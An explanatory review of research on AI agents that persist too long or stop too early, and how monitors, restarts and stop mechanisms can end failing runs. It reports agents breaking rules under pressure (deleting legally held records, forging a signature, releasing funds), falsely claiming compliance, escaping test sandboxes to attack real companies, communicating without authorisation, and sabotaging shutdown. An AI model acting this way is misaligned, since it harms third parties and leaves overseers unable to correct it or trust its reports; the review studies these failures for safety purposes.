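When an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, it often breaks the rule, and does so more often if its instructions tell it to keep going until the job is done. Developers include such instructions because agents also make the opposite mistake and stop too early.

### Stopping too early

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Push Your Agent* with PushBench, a set of tasks that each require a fixed number of items. An agent might have to find 50 items in a software project that fit a description. A program checks each item, and the run succeeds only if the agent reaches the full count. Each item is fairly easy, so an agent that falls short has probably lost track or given up.

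Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex CLI (running GPT-5.4), each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a progress checklist changed neither figure.

Agents can also keep working and still not finish. In one simple harness, GPT-4.1 mini never stopped early but ran out of steps in 92% of runs, mostly because it kept resubmitting items. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 58% of runs in the same harness.

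Forcing an agent to continue doesn't necessarily help. On a second set of tasks, which involved small checks and repairs to data files, GPT-5.4 quit early in 46% of runs and completed no tasks. When the harness blocked every early exit, the model used its whole budget in all 24 runs and still completed none. A harness that tracked the unfinished items and steered the agent back to them raised the success rate to 25%.

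*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious way that agents give up. The agents managed the finances of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month, an agent could update the accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing, and the run ended if the cash ran out. Fewer than one in five runs by the eleven models lasted the full period. Two experienced finance professionals each kept the company going to the end.

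GPT-5.4 looked into the company's position at the start and then did nothing 99% of the time. Its company lasted 43 months on average. Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts, but it never updated the accounts and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Both agents' behavior can be explained without any loyalty to past decisions, because GPT-5.4 had stopped examining the company's course and Qwen had formed an optimistic plan without checking the company's own records. From the companies' records alone, though, both might look like managers who refused to change course.

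### What persistence buys

A common remedy for early stopping is to tell the agent not to stop. OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-4.1, for example, recommends telling the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the user's request. According to the guide, this reminder and others together improved results on an internal coding test by nearly 20%.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompting agents to persist helps on ten hard optimisation problems in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They added a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and the harness automatically prompted it to continue, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop before reaching the goal. These additions raised the share of runs with a valid submitted solution from 60% to 79%. Agents with the additions also made two and a half times as many tool calls, and their solutions had stopped improving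 by the fourth re-prompt.

### What it costs when the task is impossible

The same researchers gave agents three tasks that nobody could complete within the rules. In the first, the agent had to bring a store of records below its size limit, which was possible only by deleting records under a legal hold. In the second, it had to release a new software version, but the release manager had not yet issued the required approval token. In the third, it had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the company could not share under a privacy policy. In each task, the agent could stop, leave the protected material alone and report the problem.

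Across four models, the persistence instructions and re-prompts doubled the rate of violations, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8% in the three models with publicly available weights, and from zero to 27.1% in GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. Agents were under some pressure to finish even without these additions, because the harness's standard instructions were already to keep working until the task was complete.

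Three tasks are a small sample, and their results differed widely. With persistence, the three open models broke the rule in 98% of software releases, while Luna never did.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. Each scenario had one version with the rule in an internal document and another in which the user stated the same rule in the request. The persistence condition combined the harness's standard completion instructions, an extra sentence telling the agent not to stop, and up to six automatic re-prompts, which were labelled as not coming from the user.

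Persistence raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it. The rule's location therefore had a larger effect than persistence did. Models also differed widely, with GLM 5.3 breaking 1.0% of the document rules under persistence and gpt-oss-120b breaking 89.7%.

Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the agent had the rule on its screen before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. Lee and colleagues had another model examine a sample of violations that occurred only with persistence. In 89% of those involving a document rule, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often justified their violations by citing the user's goal.

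In one task, Gemma 4 12B was asked to pay a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in someone else's name, and when the payment tool rejected this, it stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. After the second re-prompt, it noted that an exception was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used that exception to release the money. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model followed it through all six re-prompts.

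The agents' own reports are a poor way to catch rule violations. In the sample, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of 20 violations.

### Why a questioning user helped

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* also tested whether a user's replies could reduce violations. Each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop, it received a scripted message that never mentioned the rule. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation.

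| User | Scripted message | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no added persistence | None | 38.9 | 0 |
| None | None | 68.8 | 27.1 |
| Silent | A note that the user has not responded | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Assenting | Approval to continue | 48.6 | 6.2 |
| Delegating | An expression of trust and a request to keep going | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| Questioning | Is the agent confident in what it just did, and why? | 41.7 | 2.1 |

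With the questioning user, the open models' rate fell almost to what it was without added persistence. This is probably because the agent has to explain its last action before taking the next one, which gives it a chance to notice that the rule forbids what it is doing. A user who merely approves gives it no such chance, and the agent may take an expression of trust as permission.

Another test partly supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues told agents working without a user to keep notes on their actions and the basis for each decision. Across three models, this reduced the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4%, while a user who questioned the agents reduced it to 25.0%. But gpt-oss-20b wrote the notes in every run and still broke the rules just as often. Agents in *Unfinished-Bench* also often wrote a rule down and then broke it, so putting the rule into words is not always enough. Having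 to answer someone may help in a way that keeping private notes does not.

The paper groups the silent, assenting and delegating users together as "quiet" and concludes that violations stay high with all of them. The figures don't fully support this. In the open models, violation rates were about 20 points lower with the silent and assenting users than with no user. Violations occurred in only eight more runs out of 144 with the silent user than with the questioning user, which could be chance. Runs with a user also included a one-off approval step before the agent's first change to a file or database, which may have made agents more careful whatever the user wrote. The clearest finding is that expressing trust removed nearly all the benefit of having a user, but only in the open models. Luna did no worse with the delegating user than with the assenting one.

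### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which some tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share discoveries. The agents rarely gave up, and they often turned to methods further outside the rules as they went on.

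OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and getting around their environment. The test also lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The company has paused some training and is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

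Some of the agents already had the answer they needed but continued for days because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The extra work gained them nothing. The effort they had already spent need not explain why they continued, since a new agent with the same false belief would have had the same reason to continue.

The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

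In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models. It said their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about one time in twenty.

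Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times and, during the run, broke into a third party's computer. Its failure to stop therefore reflects the harness as much as the model.

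Agents have also caused trouble with internet access that testers gave them on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

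### Is this escalation of commitment?

These agents mostly kept going when stopping would have been better, but there is much weaker evidence that they did so because of what they had already invested.

A drive to complete a task is different from an effect of sunk effort. In the decision rule, an agent with a completion drive sets V, the payoff from finishing, too high from the first step. The effect of sunk effort should grow as the work accumulates. Suppose the agent paying the research grant discovers the missing signature on its second step. With a strong completion drive, it may release the money immediately. If sunk effort is the cause, it should be more likely to release the money after forty steps of preparation than after two, even when the instructions and the remaining work are the same.

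Both experiments on impossible tasks varied the pressure to finish but not the amount of work already done. In *Unfinished-Bench*, half of the violations that appeared only with persistence came before any re-prompt, so the initial instructions were often enough to produce a violation. But the agents had usually done some work by then. Persistence also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, so the agents under more pressure had also done more work.

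OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, but a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find it.

Anthropic's investigation came closest to testing the effect of past activity. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it also contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence.

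The effect is large, but three turns are a small investment in a run of almost 1,900 actions. The reminder also became less recent with each turn. A fair comparison would put the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder, as Xiao and Yu did with their neutral histories. This could separate the effect of the model's own activity from the effect of the reminder's distance. Even if the activity were responsible, the model might only be continuing the pattern in its context.

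The model's judgement also changed as it worked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. In a person, this change would look like an attempt to justify the earlier decision. But the model's context was also filling up with its own statements that the environment was simulated, which could have caused the same change.

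Misjudgement can't be the whole explanation either. Researchers added evidence that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then noted this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that way of publishing the software only when told explicitly that it was acting on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

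An experiment could separate the two causes by starting agents at the point where a rule blocks the normal way of finishing. Some agents would have a short record of legitimate work and others a long one, with neutral text added to make the contexts equally long. Half of each group would also receive an instruction to see the task through. If violations depended only on the instruction, the cause would be a completion drive, and the remedy would be to change the instruction or make stopping an acceptable result. If violations rose with the amount of earlier work, handing the task to a fresh agent with a short summary might help.

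## How can a failing run be stopped without losing good ones?

Stopping runs early is worthwhile only if the money it saves exceeds the cost of monitoring the runs plus the value of the successes it prevents. A harness that stops runs early will inevitably stop some that would have succeeded, which are called false aborts, because nobody can tell partway through exactly which runs will fail.

### When stopping pays

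In an invented example, a company gives an agent 100 repair tasks at $1 each, and 60 runs succeed, so each success costs $1.67. The company then adds a monitor that costs $3 in total. The monitor stops 20 failing runs and 3 that would have succeeded, which avoids $15 of spending. The company now pays $88 for 57 successes, or $1.54 each. If the monitor had cost $12, each success would have cost $1.70, which is more than without the monitor.

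Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general condition. Let g be the share of the original spending that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and r the share of successful runs lost to false aborts. Stopping multiplies the cost per retained success by

(1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − r)

This is below 1 only when g > m + r. In the example, g is 0.15 and r is 3/60, or 0.05, so the monitor pays for itself if it costs less than $10.

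This measure values a lost success at only the average cost of producing one. That is fair if the company has a long list of similar tasks and can spend the savings on the next ones, but it understates the loss if each task matters. If every repair were worth $20, the company would give up $60 worth of repairs to save $12.

### A cheap monitor trained on outcomes

StopLoss is a monitor for coding agents. To build it, Liang and colleagues took finished runs on 4,867 programming tasks and labelled earlier stretches of each run by whether the run passed its tests. A sensible third step is therefore labelled a failure if the run later failed. This makes the labels noisy, but nobody has to judge individual steps.

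The researchers then trained small language models to predict the label from the step number and the last three actions with their results. The main version averages the scores of five such models. It checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. Each check costs about $0.0002 because the models output only a probability that the run should end.

To set the threshold, the researchers took a separate group of successful runs and recorded each run's highest failure score, because a single score over the threshold ends a run. They then chose a threshold that at most 5% of these runs would have crossed.

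They tested the monitor by replaying finished runs of two agents on two public sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro.

| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per success | Successes kept | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
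| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

On Verified, the monitor stopped just 6 of Luna's 119 failing runs and none of Sonnet's, so for Sonnet it only added its own cost. With Luna on Pro, total spending fell by about 45%, but the monitor also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, more than five times the intended share. The researchers had set Luna's threshold on other tasks. Successful runs on Pro were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake, and their scores may also have been higher. A developer who moves a monitor to new work should therefore reset the threshold using successful runs from that work.

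Liang and colleagues also used large general-purpose models to assess the same stretches. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study when assessing Sonnet's Verified runs. Given one stretch from a failing run and one from a successful run at a similar level of spending, it would rate the failing one as riskier about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for StopLoss. It stopped 32% of the failing runs, kept 96% of the successful ones and avoided 16.0% of the spending, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves. The formula gives (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) ÷ 0.957, or about 1.35, so the cost per success rose by about a third.

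Opus 5 did much better on Pro, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive and each check was cheaper. It reduced the cost per success by 26.5%. StopLoss reduced it slightly more, but Opus 5 kept 102 of the 107 successes, compared with 98 for StopLoss. Opus 5 was the better monitor if a solved task is worth far more than the computing.

### Reading the model's internal activity

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses activations, the numbers an agent's model computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether a run will fail. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction for each of the first six rounds of a run. The run ends if a probe's score exceeds the threshold for that round.

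The developer chooses what share of successful runs should survive all six checks. Setting each check separately doesn't determine that share, because it also depends on how much the checks overlap. If two checks each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings. They chose the one that saved the most computation while keeping the target share of successful runs, plus a margin of two percentage points.

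The method was tested on replayed runs by three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. It saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens when the target was to keep 90% of successes, and 14% to 45% when the target was 95%. The average share of successes kept was always within 2.4 percentage points of the target. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the method saved 11% of tokens with the largest model at a 95% target, but only 1% to 4% with the smallest. The smallest model had few successes to calibrate on, so the method let most of its runs continue.

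Showing that checks rarely stop good runs takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the checks spare at least 99% of successful runs. Even if the checks stop none of the successful runs in a new sample, the sample must contain at least 299 of them. If the checks actually stopped 1% of successful runs, the chance of their stopping none of 299 would be 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. To show with the same confidence that the checks spare at least 90%, 29 successful runs are enough if none are stopped.

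The probes often detected likely failure in the first round, before simple measures of behaviour, such as the number of error messages, were much use. Past effort can't explain a failure that can be predicted so early, though it might explain why the agent keeps going later. The probes also did far better than the confidence agents stated mid-run in the studies described earlier, although those studies used different tasks. But customers of commercial models usually can't see the activations that the probes read. Ruan and colleagues also measured savings in tokens rather than money or time.

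### Step limits

A step limit needs no extra computation, and it can catch failing runs because they tend to be longer than successful ones. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a limit with a small monitor on programming tasks. The monitor has 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. It was trained on final outcomes and on how many of the required tests the code passed at each point.

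When both methods were set to stop 5% of successful runs, the step limit saved 10 to 12% of tokens across four models, and the monitor saved 15 to 20%. Both pass the break-even test. When they were set to stop 25%, the step limit saved 28 to 38% and the monitor 32 to 50%. Losing a quarter of the successes is acceptable only if they are easy to replace or a second attempt can recover them.

The right limit depends heavily on the model. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, used recorded runs to calculate the effect of restarting an agent after 16 model calls, within a total of 30. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised the success rate on seven programming tasks by 2.3 percentage points, but this gain came from one failed run on one task and disappeared when the researchers added 12 new tasks. For a DeepSeek model on the same seven tasks, restarting cut the success rate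 from 69% to 26%, because many of that model's successes came after the sixteenth call. The enforced rule in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* similarly cut off agents whose search tool was about to recover.

### Starting again

Ending a failing run saves money but doesn't solve the task. Whether a restart solves more tasks depends on how likely the second attempt is to work, as Jain and Vedam show with a simple calculation. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm catches 90% of the failing runs but also stops 10% of the successful ones. If a restart succeeds with probability p, the change in the success rate is

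0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

The same alarm lowers the success rate by 5 points if restarts never work and raises it by 35 points if they work 80% of the time. Restarts often have a low chance of working, because runs that trigger an alarm tend to be on hard tasks.

Wang, Lyu and their co-authors tested two kinds of restart with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a target of stopping 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch changed the success rate from 66.6% to 66.8% and used 18% more tokens overall. In the other version, the new agent also started with an empty context, but it could inspect the stopped run's code changes and apply them. This raised the success rate to 71.8% and used 44% more tokens. Tokens per success rose by about a third, so this kind of restart produces more successes but doesn't save money.

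Giving the new agent the old code helped it solve more of the tasks that had been failing and undid much of the harm from false aborts. Only 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs ended in failure, compared with 27.5% when the new agent started from nothing. Part of this benefit came from letting the stopped agent finish its current edits first. The researchers left out a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led the new agent back to the old reasoning.

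Jain and Vedam had less success with a similar method, which cleared an agent's conversation but kept its files after three invalid tool calls in a row. None of 20 runs with the reset succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. The test was small and used only four hard tasks. The new agent also had to start from the old edits, whereas Wang, Lyu and their co-authors made using those edits optional.

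Clearing the context can also fail because the same model repeats its mistake. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents retry a puzzle in which moving screws into the last free holes makes the board unsolvable. Some agents kept the record of their failed attempt, some had only a summary, and some had neither. None of the 126 retries solved the puzzle. In the larger of the two experiments, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before.

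An agent that keeps the record of its failed attempt can still recover. In *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its full history after failing 57 tasks and completed 36 of them within two more attempts.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) makes a mathematical case for restarting with a clean context, calculating that three clean attempts would solve 21% more tasks than three attempts in one continuing context. The calculation assumes that a clean attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time and one that follows a failure in the same context only 11.3% of the time. It also assumes that every clean attempt has the same chance of success, but a task the agent has already failed once is probably harder than average, so the 21% is likely too high. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that clearing the context also discards evidence the agent may need later.

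### Which cause each remedy addresses

Step limits and outside monitors end a run whatever the agent's reason for continuing, even if the agent has correctly judged that it is failing. A monitor can also correct for over-optimism by replacing the agent's forecast with a better one. *BAGEN* replayed runs and showed that even the agent's own forecast can be good enough to save tokens. But none of these studies tested whether the stopped runs had continued because of past effort.

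If the agent has misjudged its situation, telling it the truth may be enough to make it stop. *LongPuzzleBench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 puzzle boards that had become unsolvable. Without help, it got back to a playable board in 8 cases. In most runs it treated the rejected moves as missed clicks and tried again. When the prompt included a sentence saying that the puzzle could no longer be completed, it got back to a playable board in 23 cases. It still solved none of the puzzles in the five minutes allowed.

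Clearing the context is the only one of these remedies that targets the influence of the record itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* gives some reason to think this works, because Qwen3-Next found the useful trail in every world when it had no history. But the researchers had chosen the dead end in that test, and an agent that reached one through its own choices might make the same choices again, as the puzzle players did. Just telling an agent that someone else did the earlier work probably won't help, because this made no detectable difference to switching.

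Another option is to prevent failed actions, so that fewer enter the record. *The Cost of Failure* trained agents with an additional reward for valid tool calls. With this reward, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 41.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 31.2% when it was trained on task success alone. Failed actions took up 2.8% of the record instead of 8.7%. The cleaner record may have helped, but an agent that makes fewer invalid moves also has more moves left for the task.

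None of these experiments isolates the effect of past effort on an agent that is already stuck. Researchers could test this by waiting for an alarm, then listing the facts the agent had found and the approaches it had ruled out. Some agents would continue with the full record and the list. Others would start fresh with the same remaining budget and only the list, padded with unrelated text to the same length. If the second group did better, the full record was doing harm that neither its length nor the evidence in it could explain.

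## Does effort already spent make an agent harder to interrupt?

Past effort may make an agent slower to take up a new goal, although the evidence for this is indirect. It doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to stop, because the software around the model can end a run regardless of what the model writes next.

An agent is interruptible if people can stop or redirect it mid-task and it complies without working against them. Suppose an agent has spent forty steps repairing an online shop's payment code when the owner steps in. She may tell it to stop and leave everything as it is, to pursue a different goal, perhaps because the shop is moving to another payment company, or to undo its work and restore that morning's code.

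Stopping is easiest for the agent because it only has to take no further action. To change its goal, it has to work out which of its forty steps still help and which now get in the way. To undo its work, it has to know everything it changed and be willing to delete that work, and some actions, such as emailing customers, can't be undone.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time when the robot goes outside, it rains and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes is the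 more important job.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the future reward from each action in each situation. After an action that earns reward r, they move their estimate towards these values:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the robot back inside, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so going outside looks worse each time. Q-learning instead uses the best action the robot could have taken, which is still to carry the box. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again, as long as it gets enough uninterrupted experience. They also showed that Sarsa does the same if its estimate uses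 the action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" left open whether its result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. If training gives no reward for runs that a user stopped, an agent could learn to avoid whatever tends to make users stop it, such as admitting that the work is going badly.

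The theory concerns interruptions over the whole of training, so it doesn't predict that forty steps of work will make an agent harder to interrupt than two. Its goal is also an agent that ignores the possibility of future interruptions, which isn't always what people want. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent with advance notice of an interruption should prepare for it, and that this may need a completely different solution. For example, an agent that knows the owner will stop it at five o'clock shouldn't be halfway through changing the payment code then.

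### When an agent gains by deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have its own reasons to leave the off switch alone. In their game, the agent is considering an action that is worth U to a human, and it wants whatever is best for her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for her decision. The agent is unsure what U is. The human knows, and she allows the action only if U isn't negative. Waiting is therefore worth

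E[max(U, 0)]

which is the average value of U after replacing every negative value with zero. Acting immediately is worth E[U], the ordinary average. Waiting can never be worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the agent wants to replace the shop's payment code, and this will be worth either +10 or −10 to the owner. If the agent is 70% confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. Waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, because the owner will block the plan if it is bad. The table shows how this changes with the agent's confidence, and what happens if the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

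| Agent's confidence in its plan | Act immediately | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 99% confidence, the agent expects to gain only 0.1 by waiting for a perfect owner, so even a small loss from delay would outweigh the gain. With the fallible owner, it expects to do better by going ahead without her. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the owner's chance of being wrong is lower than the chance the agent gives its own plan of being wrong.

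That is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. But if plans that it rates at 99% are good only 70% of the time, acting is actually worth 4, less than the 6 it could have had by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. An agent that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, so making agents doubt everything would not solve the problem.

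The fallible human in the original paper errs mostly when little is at stake, and many of the paper's results assume that the agent's belief about U is bell-shaped. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

In the game, past effort affects whether an agent defers only if it changes what the agent believes or wants. A sunk cost made Arkes and Blumer's students more optimistic. If past effort also made agents more optimistic, which they often are to excess already, they would expect to gain less by deferring. But an agent that correctly expects its plan to work may still be mistaken about whether the user wants it. For example, it may be able to repair a shop's payment code, as it predicted, but be wrong to continue because the shop has changed payment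 companies.

### Interrupting agents on the web

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents handle a change of goal. They used 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map service. For each task, they wrote an initial request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message that fixed it. They used three types of change: additions supplied a missing detail, revisions corrected an error, and retractions removed a condition. None of the messages included an instruction to stop or to undo work.

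The researchers first let each agent pursue the initial request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. The table gives percentages, calculated from the published counts, of tasks in which the agent met the user's final request, first without the message and then with it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
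|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

All six models used the messages to some extent. The gains were largest for revisions, where an agent that missed the correction almost always failed. They were smaller for retractions, because an agent that still followed the unnecessary condition sometimes reached the right result. Most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message.

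Even the best model failed almost half the time, but the interruption may not have caused all of those failures, because agents would probably fail some of these tasks even with the full, correct request from the start. Measuring the harm from interrupting would require runs with that full request. In the comparison runs, the agents never received the missing information.

To recover from an interruption, the models generated more text but took few extra actions. For additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while the amount of text rose by 8% for Opus, 22% for Sonnet and 44% for Haiku. Much of Haiku's extra text was wasted. It generated about 2,600 more tokens after being interrupted in runs that failed both with and without the message, compared with about 330 more in runs that succeeded only with the message. Sonnet failed four tasks that it had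 completed without the message, and took about 22 more actions on each.

In one of the map tasks, an agent can accept a new goal and still work towards the old one. The user wants to know how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive. The agent enters a starting point in downtown Pittsburgh and asks for directions. The user then says the journey should start from Randyland, a local landmark. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the time difference for the old route. In the successful run, it changes the starting point, requests new directions and then answers.

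Zou and colleagues call this continuing on stale assumptions. The user may not notice, because the agent has replied sensibly and produced a plausible number. The same thing could happen with the payment code if the agent agreed to switch payment companies but kept testing against the old one. An agent can do this without any loyalty to past work, since it may have overlooked that its earlier actions still affect the result, or understood the message but failed to act on it.

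### Does a later interruption work less well?

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived, sending it after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original run. This comes closest to testing the effect of past effort. An agent that sticks to its earlier work should succeed less often when the message comes late. Opus's success rate instead rose from 47% of tasks with the earliest message to 57% with the latest. Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%, a difference of eight tasks that could easily be chance.

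The paper concludes that smaller models do worse with late messages, but its figures for them are unreliable. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every website at the last three positions, as do Qwen and Mistral at the last position. Someone probably copied rows by mistake.

The results for Opus don't prove that past effort is harmless either. An agent interrupted late has more work to reconsider but also knows the website better, and the two effects could cancel out. The agent's response to a change of goal also doesn't show how it would respond to a request to stop.

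An agent close to finishing a task loses more by stopping, even if it ignores past effort, because it needs little more work to get the result. A test of whether past effort makes agents harder to interrupt would therefore have to keep the remaining work the same. Researchers could give agents the same unfinished task after a short or a long history of work on it, tell them to stop, and count the actions they take afterwards.

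### Stopping the software around the model

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites experiments in which language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a reliable stop can't depend on the model's cooperation and doesn't need to, because a model can act only through the software around it. Someone who controls that software can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes.

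Stronger instructions are a poor substitute for a stop mechanism, because they are only one of the things in the model's context that affect what it does. Agents can also stop too easily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop mechanism therefore needs to check who is giving the order.

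Many AI systems lack a mechanism for stopping them. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent or a physical system, they usually lacked the technical means. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, they usually lacked the legal authority.

Perez wrote in October 2026 that no leading developer's safety framework provided for halting a model that was already running. The next month, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for halting models used in the company's research. The system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

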